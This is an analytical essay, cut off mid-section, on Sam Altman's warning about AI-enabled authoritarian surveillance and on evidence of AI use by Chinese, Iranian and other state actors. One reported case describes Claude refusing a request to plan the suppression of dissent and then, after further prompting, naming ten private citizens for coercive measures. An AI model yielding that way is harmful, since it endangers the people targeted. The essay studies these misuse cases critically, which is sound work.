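# Sam Altman's warning that authoritarian governments could use AI for mass surveillance

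## What did Altman write, and how has he restated it since?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In "Three Observations", an essay posted on his personal blog on 9 February 2025, Altman (2025) wrote that he could see two likely paths for artificial intelligence. Either individuals get more power over the technology, or authoritarian governments use it to watch and control the people they rule.

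Altman dropped out of Stanford University at 19 to found a social network called Loopt, and was president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator before OpenAI, according to TED Radio Hour's *What OpenAI's Sam Altman thinks of AI disaster scenarios*. He and his co-founders started OpenAI in 2015 as a research laboratory. It became a product company with ChatGPT, which it released on 30 November 2022. A month before "Three Observations", Altman put ChatGPT's audience at more than 300 million people a week. So the essay is partly a statement of belief, but Altman also has a large commercial interest in how freely people may use AI.

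### The three observations

The essay opens with OpenAI's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Altman calls AGI "a weakly defined term" and uses it to mean, roughly, a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. In a footnote, he says he does not mean to reinterpret the definitions that govern OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. He then makes three claims about the economics of AI.

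The first is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly computing power and data. Each equal step up in intelligence therefore requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. If one step takes ten times as much, two steps take a hundred times as much. Altman bases this on scaling laws, the measured curves that relate a model's performance to its resources, which he says hold over many orders of magnitude.

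His second claim is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. For example, he says the price per token (the fragment of text that a model reads or writes) dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. That is much faster than his rule, which would give a drop of roughly 20- or 30-fold over the same period.

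Altman's third claim is that linear gains in intelligence bring socioeconomic value that grows super-exponentially. He gives no figures for this claim, though his conclusion about investment depends on it. If value grew only exponentially with intelligence, it would grow as some fixed power of spending, which might not be enough to cover that spending. If value grows faster than exponentially, it eventually exceeds spending, however steeply spending rises. He therefore sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon.

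Altman then turns to what cheap, capable AI would do to society. He asks readers to imagine a software agent that works like a fairly junior engineer, then a million of them, then the same in every field of knowledge work. The technical road looks "fairly clear" to him, but public policy and public opinion look less settled. The sentences about empowerment and surveillance appear in the part of the essay about policy and opinion.

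### The passage, clause by clause

Altman begins by writing that "many of us", presumably people at OpenAI, expect to have to give people "more control over the technology" than in the past. This is weaker than a commitment to do so. The only concrete measure he gives for this is "open-sourcing more". For AI models, that usually means releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify them. Once others have copies, the developer can no longer withdraw the model or enforce rules on its use.

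Altman then writes that there is "a balance between safety and individual empowerment", and that it will require trade-offs. Individual empowerment is his term for giving people this greater control, and he openly treats it as competing with safety restrictions, so more of one may mean less of the other.

As a concession, Altman writes that OpenAI never wants to be reckless and that he expects "some major decisions and limitations related to AGI safety that will be unpopular". He does not say what these limits are or who would impose them. He treats them as exceptions to a general course, writing that "directionally", as AGI comes closer, "trending more towards individual empowerment is important".

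Altman then warns that "the other likely path we can see" is one on which authoritarian governments use AI to "control their population through mass surveillance and loss of autonomy". He doesn't define these terms. In ordinary use, an authoritarian government is one that its people cannot remove by free elections and that courts and the press cannot effectively check. Mass surveillance means monitoring all or a large part of a population rather than particular suspects. In this warning citizens lose autonomy to a state, whereas Altman's later statements describe humanity as a whole losing control to AI systems.

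The warning is 25 words long, in an essay of more than a thousand. Altman names no country and describes no method of surveillance, such as cameras, face recognition or software that reads private messages. He offers no case, study or estimate to support the word "likely". A semicolon links the warning to the point about more freedom for AI's users, but he does not explain how that freedom would stop a government from spying on its citizens.

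Altman then discusses sharing the benefits of AGI widely, and he is a little more specific about economic power. He writes that the balance between capital and labour "could easily get messed up", and he raises the idea of a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI.

Altman thanks Josh Achiam, Boaz Barak and Aleksander Madry, all then researchers at OpenAI, for reviewing drafts. Barak returned to the subject in July 2026, after a discussion with Altman, in *All Watched Over*, a Windows on Theory post whose views he calls his own. He argues that developers must build the distribution of AI's power into the technology from the start, because "we may not be able to get to a decentralized future via centralized means". This is closer to an argument than anything in the 2025 passage, since it explains that waiting would be dangerous because those who gather power in order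 to hand it out later may never do so.

### How the press quoted it

BGR's *Sam Altman on how life will change once AGI steals your job* (2025) noted the next day that the essay had appeared just as political leaders and technology executives were gathering in Paris for the AI Action Summit. Other outlets focused on the line about surveillance. The headline of Fox Business' *AI will help lower prices, but could be used by authoritarian governments* mentions the danger but not Altman's remedy. The article quotes both sentences in full, including the references to open-sourcing, trade-offs and unpopular safety limits.

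In the first sentence of his Futurism article, Tangermann wrote that Altman had warned AI could lead to economic inequality while allowing authoritarian governments to control their populations. He quoted only the last ten words of Altman's warning. The quotation is accurate, but Tangermann's sentence presents surveillance as a consequence of AI, whereas Altman had presented it as the alternative to empowerment.

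Altman used the warning to argue for looser control of AI, with more models released openly and some safety restrictions given up. Someone who reads only the quoted fragment could easily think he wanted the opposite, because a warning that AI could serve dictators sounds like a reason for caution, perhaps for tighter control over who gets the most capable models.

### Later versions

Four months later, on 10 June 2025, Altman published "The Gentle Singularity" on the same blog. The essay is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He proposes that researchers first solve the alignment problem, which he describes as guaranteeing that AI systems learn and act towards what people collectively want over the long term. After that, the aim should be to make superintelligence "cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". The essay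 does not mention authoritarian governments or surveillance. In February Altman had presented safety and access as a trade-off, but in June he proposed achieving safety before widening access.

Altman's interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed on 10 September, suggests that his alarm has not grown steadily. He said he "used to worry a lot about the concentration of power" in a few people or companies. Concentration of power, here and below, means that one person, company or country gains control over others through AI. By the time of the interview, he expected billions of people to use AI and everyone who took it up to become more capable, which he found much less frightening. On whether AI would bring a radical concentration of power, he said "It looks like not," but added that the trajectory could shift again.

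Carlson then asked whether he worried about AI as a means of totalitarian control. Without answering yes or no, Altman named the one AI policy he would most like to see passed, which he calls "AI privilege." Under it, the government could not obtain what people tell a chatbot about their health or legal troubles, just as it cannot obtain what they tell a doctor or a lawyer. Carlson asked whether federal or state authorities could then demand a user's conversations without such a policy, and Altman said they could.

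This exchange is more concrete about surveillance than the essay, and it has a different focus. It concerns the United States government and records that OpenAI itself holds, and the remedy is a legal limit on the state. Wider access to AI would not protect a user whose chat history the police can already demand, and it might even add to the records.

In 2026 Altman again warned about concentrated power, this time with more emphasis on companies. Sharma (2026), in *By 2028, Intelligence May Shift to Data Centres*, reported that Altman contrasted democratised AI with concentrated control at the AI Impact Summit in India that February. In April Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote that either "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence" would hold power in the future, or people would hold it in a decentralised way. He described governments mainly as partners with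 whom OpenAI may need to solve safety problems before going further. He also returned to the trade-off in "Three Observations", but this time he could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

Altman seems to have kept two versions of the warning in use, one about concentrated power and an older one about authoritarians. In June, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* opposed power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals". In August, Altman told the podcaster David Senra he feared that a handful of companies or people would control AI, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported. In late July, *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026) described him as casting the AI race as one of democracies against authoritarians, a contrast he had drawn in the *Washington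 Post* in 2024.

Altman restated the warning most fully in mid-September 2026, in a post on X responding to an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic. Amodei had just published the essay, which called on the industry to pace the development of the most advanced AI. "There are two ways AI progress could go very badly," Altman wrote (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). One is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. The other is concentration of power. Altman wrote that the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used an extraordinarily powerful AI to impress its worldview on everyone else.

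The second danger also includes countries, though less plainly. Altman's quoted sentence mentions only a person or a company, and Scribner adds "country" in paraphrase. Kanchwala's longer account, *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, supports the addition. It says Altman recommends a "narrow middle path" on which no single country or laboratory gathers outsized power. Altman also accepted that safety work would slow OpenAI down, and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Fox Business had mentioned authoritarian governments in its 2025 headline. Its article on the new post, *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026), gave the two risks as misaligned AI and concentrated power.

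Altman raised the same two concerns at the United Nations Security Council later that month. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) summarises the executives' message as a warning about losing control of AI systems and about their getting into the wrong hands. According to webindia123's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026), Altman told the Council that developers should not train a system without a strong case that it would stay under human control, and he warned against leaving the power of advanced AI to a few companies or countries.

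By the time Altman appeared on Raj Shamani's podcast, in an episode that TechRadar's *We can't get it back* covered on 5 November 2026, he had settled on his wording. People might "intentionally or accidentally" cede the future to systems far more capable than they are, or "one person or company or country gets way too powerful". This covers far more actors than the 2025 sentence did, including democracies and OpenAI itself. But it is vaguer about the harm. It omits mass surveillance, the one specific abuse Altman had named, and a government can watch its own citizens without being powerful compared with other countries.

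In February 2025 Altman cited empowerment as a reason to relax safety restrictions, but he has since used it to argue for capping AI's capabilities. On 30 November 2026 he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a joint statement with the company, *People must remain in control of the future*. Their core belief is that AI should maximise human empowerment and keep people in control. They give this as the reason to go on building AI and also as "the reason to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying he would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. Altman said the cap could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow.

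## Does the warning support giving individuals more power over AI?

To get from the danger of authoritarian surveillance to looser restrictions on AI, Altman needs several steps that he left out of "Three Observations". A fair reconstruction looks like this:

1. As AGI comes closer, there are two likely paths. Either individuals gain more power over AI, or authoritarian governments use it to control their people. (Stated.)
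2. Strict safety restrictions keep AI in few hands. (Unstated.)
3. When few hands hold AI, authoritarian control becomes more likely. (Unstated.)
4. When many hands hold AI, authoritarian control becomes less likely. (Unstated, though the sentence makes little sense without it.)
5. So developers should give up some safety restrictions to put AI in more hands. (Stated, but more softly, as a trend with "trade-offs".)

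The conclusion also depends on a judgement that the freedom people gain outweighs the harm the restrictions would have prevented. Altman defended that judgement at some length in an October 2026 interview with Politico.

### Are there only two paths?

In "Three Observations", Altman called authoritarian surveillance "the other likely path we can see", which leaves room for paths that are less likely or harder to see. He had been more categorical in a July 2024 *Washington Post* op-ed, writing that "there is no third option" (Fortune, 2024). But there he was contrasting AI led by the United States and its allies with AI led by authoritarian powers. An American company could keep its models entirely to itself and still be on the American side, so the op-ed doesn't support the claim about individuals.

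Other futures are possible. An elected government could use AI to watch its citizens, or a handful of companies could hold the best systems, with or without a regulator over them. People could also lose control of AI, a risk Altman doesn't raise in "Three Observations", although by 2026 he was naming it as one of the two great dangers. In "The Gentle Singularity" he proposed something closer to a middle course, in which users have a lot of freedom within "broad bounds society has to decide on".

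A government could also follow both paths at once, by letting everyone use a cheap chatbot and having the police read the conversations. The remaining part of the premise, that AI-assisted repression is a likely danger, is plausible, but knowing this isn't enough to work out how to prevent it.

### Do safety restrictions keep AI in few hands?

In August 2026, on David Senra's podcast, Altman came closest to arguing that individuals should have more power over AI. He said he worried that AI might escape human control, but also that fear of this could leave a few companies or people in control of it. SiliconANGLE quoted him as saying that those who "feel a need to protect the world" may conclude that "we should trade off a lot of liberty for safety". The reporter took this as a dig at Dario Amodei, but Altman names nobody in the quoted remarks.

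According to *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026), Altman said some people think AI is so dangerous that one laboratory should hold it and share the gains. He said he understood this view but called it "a completely unacceptable trade-off".

That proposal would keep AI in few hands. Most safety restrictions are much milder, though some concentrate power more than others. If a chatbot refuses to help design a pathogen, hundreds of millions of people can still use it for everything else. Keeping a model's weights secret concentrates power more, because only the developer can then change the model or withdraw it. OpenAI does this with its best models, SiliconANGLE noted, although it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in 2025. OpenAI's customers therefore have wide access to its strongest AI but very little control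 over it, and Altman said in the essay that people would need more control.

The economics that Altman sets out in the same essay imply that the biggest spenders would have the strongest AI systems even if nobody restricted access. If each step up in intelligence takes ten times the resources, a government or company that spends 1,000 times as much as everyone else is three steps ahead. If the value of intelligence grows faster than exponentially, as he believes, being three steps ahead eventually multiplies that value by more than 1,000, so the advantage is out of proportion to the spending. But if the cost of a given level of AI falls tenfold every year, as he also claims, something 1,000 times too expensive for an ordinary person becomes affordable in three years. On these assumptions, everyone gets powerful AI, but the richest get it three years earlier and have something better by the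 time everyone else has it.

So the premise holds for rules on who may build or possess the most capable models, but it is weak for rules on what a model will help its users do, which are the restrictions most people encounter.

### Would wider access restrain a surveillance state?

There is a good case that concentrating control of AI helps a would-be autocrat. If a country has three powerful AI systems, its ruler needs to coerce only three companies. AI can also replace the many officials that repression has always needed, some of whom might refuse to help or might talk to the press.

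*Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a post on the Windows on Theory blog, considers what could happen if AI agents replaced the staff of the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency. The post suggests current models are already nearly good enough to do this. The agency's leaders could open tax investigations into their political enemies on a large scale. Even a well-behaved agent might fail to detect that someone had picked its target for political reasons, whereas a human auditor who reads the news at home might work it out.

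I find this more worrying than Altman's version, because it takes place in a democracy.

The example also counts against Altman's remedy of giving individuals more power over AI. The tax agency's advantage is that it holds everyone's tax records and can compel people to answer, not that it has better AI than the public. A person targeted for an audit could use the same model to respond more competently, but would still have to go through the audit.

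Releasing a model's weights to the public makes it available to authoritarian governments as well as to their citizens. A company that runs a closed model can refuse to serve a secret police force, or cut it off after discovering how it uses the model. This safeguard is weak, because governments can pressure companies, but publishing the weights removes it. A government can also usually afford to run many more copies of the model than a dissident can.

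Another problem is that Altman's warning is about authoritarian governments and the people they rule, and giving Americans more control over ChatGPT doesn't help someone whose government blocks it. Open-weight models are the best case for his remedy here. A person who gets a copy can run it offline, without an account, and use it to translate banned material or write software that evades censorship, but their government can download the same model.

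On a more charitable reading, Altman wants to stop democracies from turning authoritarian. Citizens with capable AI could examine public spending, challenge officials in court and organise more easily. This is plausible, but it depends on courts, elections and a free press, which authoritarian governments disable. Wide access to AI might help people defend those institutions while they still function. It is a poor substitute for them once they have stopped functioning, and Altman does not explain how it could be a better one.

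### Could wider access bring more surveillance?

The most serious objection is that if many people have dangerous tools, governments have a reason to watch everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this argument for technology in general in his paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided one largely by luck. Nuclear weapons, for example, require materials that are very hard to produce. If physics had allowed anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery, cities might not have survived the discovery. Threats of punishment would not have been enough to protect them, because among billions of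 people a few would destroy a city even if they died doing it.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no effective system of global governance exists, and people have a wide range of motives, including destructive ones. If a single person could cause a catastrophe, the state would need to stop almost every attempt in advance. Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software scans the recordings, and officers review anything suspicious. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, and he acknowledges that such a system could entrench a tyranny, but he argues that a technology that let one person cause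 a catastrophe would create a strong reason to build the system anyway.

An open-weight model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus would come close to Bostrom's example. If a billion people had the model and one in a million wanted to use it that way, that would be a thousand people. Voters might then demand mass surveillance themselves, including in democracies. Wider access would then lead to the surveillance that Altman presented as the alternative to it.

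Altman made much the same connection in July 2025, when he said on the comedian Theo Von's podcast that he was worried more AI in the world would make the world want more surveillance. He said governments would ask how they could know that people weren't using it to make bombs or bioweapons. "I'm very afraid of that," he said in This Past Weekend's *#599* (2025). He wanted to defend privacy but was "totally willing to compromise some privacy for collective safety". He also thought governments had historically taken this much too far. *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* (Harvey, 2025) reports that later in the conversation he agreed that widespread face recognition was probably inevitable. He expected it to make cities safer but found the loss of privacy dystopian.

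Altman came back to the idea in October 2026, in Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*. He described the bleak future that he thinks the public hears about from AI companies, including a technology so dangerous that it required "a crazy surveillance state". He was voicing other people's impression, and he complained that the industry had failed to explain why the risks were worth taking.

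The objection's strength depends on whether defence can keep up with attack. It might in software. Altman told Cheeky Pint that models were finding more serious flaws in existing code than people expected, but that the same models could help engineers redesign routers and operating systems from scratch. Defence looks much harder in biology, since nobody can redesign the human body in response to a new virus.

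Altman's trade-off between safety and empowerment leaves out restrictions that could serve both. If a widely used model reliably refuses to help with bioweapons, a government has less reason to read everyone's conversations with it. Removing the restriction gives users more freedom from the developer but may leave them with less freedom from the state. This protection is imperfect because companies often enforce their rules by scanning what users write, and that creates records the authorities may demand.

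### Altman's answer, and Amodei's alternative

In the Politico interview, published in early October 2026, Altman was asked how OpenAI's view of regulation differed from Anthropic's. He said the world should accept "some bad things" that come with wide access, for the sake of AI's benefits and people's agency. TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things"* (2026) also quoted him as saying that OpenAI's "lighter touch" approach meant accepting some harm while society learned to be resilient. He would not give up wide access even for a world without major hacks or scams, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI.

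Altman did set a limit on the risks people should accept. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*, quotes him as saying people should "accept bounded risks, accept risks that we understand", but not "the really catastrophic risk". Altman also argued that denying people the benefits of AI and control over their future was another way for things to go "horribly wrong".

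This is a reasonable answer for scams, since societies tolerate a good deal of fraud without putting a camera on everyone. It doesn't address Bostrom's argument, which is about catastrophes. The ratio of good uses to bad ones matters much less there, because a billion helpful conversations don't make up for one pandemic. Altman effectively concedes this by excluding catastrophic risk, but then someone has to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to spread, and has to do so before release if the weights will be public. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the industry, objected to who would benefit. TechSpot quotes his version of Altman's message as "suck it up, so you can make us rich and powerful".

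Amodei has a similar fear of AI-enabled autocracy. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he wrote that AI would probably improve the propaganda and surveillance that autocrats use, and that he saw no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy by itself. He proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in powerful AI, partly by restricting their adversaries' access to advanced chips, and then share the benefits with countries that joined them. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued that democracies themselves must not conduct domestic mass surveillance. He also worried about empowering individuals, because AI could give those who want to kill large numbers of people the expertise they have usually lacked.

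Altman would spread AI more widely, while Amodei would put checks on the strongest models and legal limits on the state. In 2026 Amodei proposed a regulator modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees air safety. As Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it, the regulator could require tests and audits of AI models, and block or reverse the release of any that failed its safety standard. According to Stanciuc, an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the company's proposed rules would cover only frontier models, the most advanced ones. Such rules would fall far short of giving one laboratory control of all AI, though they would affect the models that matter most for concentration of power.

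The two companies disagree less in practice than their chief executives' rhetoric suggests. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that in August 2026 OpenAI backed a California law that makes AI companies publish safety frameworks and report any loss of control of a model, and asked for it to also require monitoring of models during development. The companies disagree more about whether a government should have the power to stop a release. Altman's warning has some force here, because an official who can block a model for safety reasons might also block one for political reasons. But that is a reason for courts and legislatures to constrain the regulator, and it gives little support to loosening the safety restrictions on the models themselves.

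## Does AI strengthen authoritarian surveillance, and does wide access weaken it?

A state that wants to watch its whole population has to collect records, read them, match them to names, and do something about the people it picks out. Governments could tap phones, open letters and install cameras long before language models existed, but the later steps took people. Somebody had to listen to the tape, remember that the same name had come up in another file, and decide whether to send an officer, so a state could collect far more than it could use.

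### What AI makes cheaper

Face recognition automated part of the matching. The software turns a face into a list of numbers and looks for the closest list in a database of photographs, so a camera system can identify a stranger. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute think tank, cites a Chinese police newspaper's account of a 2020 arrest in Hangzhou. The city's system matched a man on the street to a known fugitive, and officers arrested him within 17 minutes.

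Language models can do much of the reading that mass surveillance requires. Older filters searched for banned words, which people could avoid with puns and code words. A language model can often work out what a message is about even when it contains no banned words. It can also summarise the message and rate how hostile the writer seems to be towards the government.

Linking records from different offices is harder, and Chinese cities have spent years on it. Ryan and colleagues describe the "City Brain" in Shanghai's Pudong district, a control system that drew on at least 290,000 cameras, according to 2021 press reports. A 2023 tender for one town in the district specified software to spot illegally parked vehicles and to "monitor crowd gatherings in real time and trigger alarms". A city that buys such a system to enforce parking rules can also use it to monitor protests.

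A hypothetical country of 50 million adults, each producing 4,000 tokens of text a day (roughly 3,000 English words), would generate 200 billion tokens a day. At an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, a model could read all of it for $20,000 a day, or about 15 cents per adult per year. The rate of decline in Altman's essay implies a tenfold price fall within a year, which would cut the bill to $2,000 a day. Human readers at 250 words a minute would need ten million hours to read each day's text, which is an eight-hour day for 1.25 million people.

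A government would also have to pay to collect messages and to act on the results. Messages are easy to collect if the company running the app can read them and has to cooperate, but hard if the app encrypts them end to end. Acting on the results may be the largest expense. If the model wrongly flagged one in a thousand of 50 million adults, the police would have 50,000 false leads each day.

A government that doesn't mind punishing the wrong people can avoid much of that expense. In Xinjiang, where China has detained Uyghurs on a large scale, early versions of a police platform wrongly rated some people as high risk. Police had orders to follow the platform without question, according to Ryan and colleagues.

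### Face recognition and unrest

The strongest statistical evidence that AI surveillance helps a government keep control predates ChatGPT. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied China's prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news articles. They then searched nearly three million government contracts and found 28,023 purchases from face-recognition firms by police and other security bodies.

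When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation), security agencies' purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest. The economists repeated the calculation using only the unrest they could predict from local weather and from whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. This should remove the influence of most local factors that drive both unrest and police spending, and the estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

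Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, which makes it harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared prefectures when the weather favoured unrest. Where the police's accumulated stock of AI was one standard deviation larger, such weather increased unrest by about a quarter less. Where police had built up both AI and high-resolution cameras, the increase was about half as large. Cameras without AI did not reduce unrest, which fits the idea that governments had enough pictures but too few people to identify the faces in them. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference either.

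Unlike the weather, the stock of AI is not close to random, so something else about the prefectures that bought it could explain part of the result. The estimate of a quarter is also imprecise. In two of the four versions of the calculation, it is statistically significant only at the loose 10% level. Censorship of the news might hide some unrest, though the results were similar for protests and for milder events, which censors tend to treat differently. The economists do not believe that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

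They also found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying the software, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is relevant to the worry that AI could replace officials who might refuse an order, though they did not measure refusals.

The same technology has spread abroad. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, and the United States was second with 215. Mature democracies averaged 18.2 deals per country, against 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. But autocracies and weak democracies bought more from China (2.2 deals against 1.6), and they bought more surveillance AI than their imports of other advanced technologies would predict. They were especially likely to buy from China in years of unrest, while American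 exports did not show this pattern.

A camera deal doesn't prove repression, since a city can use the cameras to manage traffic, and the data include sales between private companies. Beraja and colleagues found that purchases during unrest coincided with a wider decline in democratic institutions, but the purchases may not have caused it, because a government that is dismantling its courts may also be buying cameras.

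### Language models in censorship and policing

Newer evidence covers language models, though none of the studies discussed here has yet linked them to unrest with comparable statistics. Ryan and colleagues report that AI now does much of China's online censorship and can delete banned material within seconds. They reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and concluded that companies still need people to interpret satire, coded speech and changes in what is politically sensitive. AI censorship is also weaker in Uyghur and Tibetan, because companies have little commercial reason to build good models for small languages. The Chinese government is paying for such models itself, with the stated purpose of monitoring what people say in those languages.

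Many Chinese police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had adopted models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. One county force in Gansu said its system could analyse suspects' movements and the features of vehicles. Prosecutors in Shanghai have a system that recommends whether to charge someone and what sentence to seek. A prosecutor who disagrees with a recommendation to prosecute has to give reasons and send an approval form to a superior.

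Most of this evidence comes from tenders, state media and the agencies' own announcements, which are better evidence of what officials want than of how well the technology works. Ryan and colleagues themselves think the use of generative AI in China's surveillance networks is at a fairly early stage.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) offers a more direct view, because the company could see what users asked its model Claude to do. One operator in China ran four streams of work at once, producing files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong practitioners and Taiwanese Christians. The files had a section for facts that officials could use as leverage over the person. Anthropic believes the unit once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month.

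In another case, a city's cyber police used Claude to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports. A user linked to that unit asked for a weekly report on suppressing dissent. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for measures such as close monitoring and coercive summonses. An Iranian unit had Claude help analyse 155,216 tweets, from which it picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

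Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such use is. The company also has an interest in showing that developers who keep control of their models can catch abusers. But the cases are hard to dismiss as sales talk by police suppliers, because the users were already doing the work.

### What OpenAI saw, and what it could not see

OpenAI published its first case of an AI-powered surveillance tool of this kind in February 2025, the month of Altman's essay. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of accounts, probably from China, whose users had ChatGPT write sales pitches and debug code for a social media monitoring tool. The users claimed that the tool sent Chinese security services real-time reports on protests in the West, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT "Seem to Originate from China"*.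 The tool itself seemed to run on another company's model. Axios reported that OpenAI banned the accounts under its rules against communications surveillance and unauthorised monitoring of individuals.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes two more proposals. One user asked ChatGPT for promotional material and project plans for a "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, YouTube and other platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. Another, probably connected to a government body, asked for a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people linked to Uyghurs. Other users asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave them only public information, which did not identify the funders or organisers.

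OpenAI evidently sees these cases as examples of what Altman warned about, since its section on China links to "Three Observations". But it could not confirm that any Chinese agency had used either system. It had seen individuals using ChatGPT rather than adoption by whole institutions, and called its evidence "a limited snapshot".

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) is mainly about propaganda, but one group it describes also asked ChatGPT to design a system for collecting "harmful" posts by "key persons", analysing their videos and sending alerts. ChatGPT replied with about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but did not suggest how to collect it. The users wrote like people in China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to.

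### Do states use open-weight models too?

Authoritarian governments do use open-weight models for surveillance, and a company that monitors its own chatbot will usually miss it. The surveillance tool from February 2025 may have been an early case. eWeek reported that OpenAI had linked it to a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, though Meta did not confirm this.

Better evidence came a year later, when a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish progress reports on what they called "cyber special operations". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes these as campaigns to harass and discredit critics at home and abroad, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The reports mentioned locally run models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. In mid-October 2025, the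 same person had asked ChatGPT to help with a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and it had refused. About two weeks later, they returned with a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

Open weights may not make much difference to China, which could order its own companies to supply closed models to the police. They could matter more to a state without an AI industry. According to Anthropic, one Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant, used the model to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards across all three national mobile networks. An officer can request an AI-written file on any phone number, and the subscriber had the warrant check removed from that feature.

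Anthropic banned the account, which stopped the design work but could not shut down the finished platform, because it runs on local models on the agency's premises. Anthropic doesn't name those models, but published weights would be the obvious source for a country like Mali. The case is also awkward for Altman's argument because AI empowered a private individual, who used it to build a surveillance system for the state.

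### Does AI in private hands help people escape surveillance?

This half of Altman's claim, that wide access to AI weakens surveillance, has much less evidence behind it. The studies and company reports above do not measure how many dissidents use AI to get round censorship, or whether it protects them from punishment. Beraja and colleagues counted what the police bought but had no matching data on what citizens used. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them, but its account of Chinese surveillance includes no such comparison. A proper test might compare similar groups with and without access to a capable model, and check whether banned material spread further or the police caught fewer people in the group with access.

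So far there are only hints that wide access to AI weakens surveillance. If Chinese censors still rely on human reviewers to understand satire and coded speech, a chatbot could help people evade them by inventing code words faster than the reviewers learn them. But Ryan and colleagues expect that reliance to shrink. Evasion can also attract attention. The Malian platform flags people who use encryption or a VPN, a service that hides which sites someone visits, so AI that helped a person set up a VPN might get them flagged. A chatbot also can't hide a face from a street camera or delete a travel booking from an airline's records.

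Private groups can also use AI to watch people. Anthropic found a network linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled group that opposes the Iranian government, using Claude to profile people inside Iran. The network had collected material from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. The group apparently wanted to tailor its propaganda to them, but the Iranian security services would also find the files very useful if they obtained them.

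## How does the warning fit OpenAI's case for democratic AI?

Two years before Altman's essay, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) warned that superintelligence could do grievous harm to the world if it were misaligned or if "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead" used it. That regime is dangerous because it is far ahead of other countries. Altman's essay warns about mass surveillance of a regime's own citizens, which doesn't require a lead.

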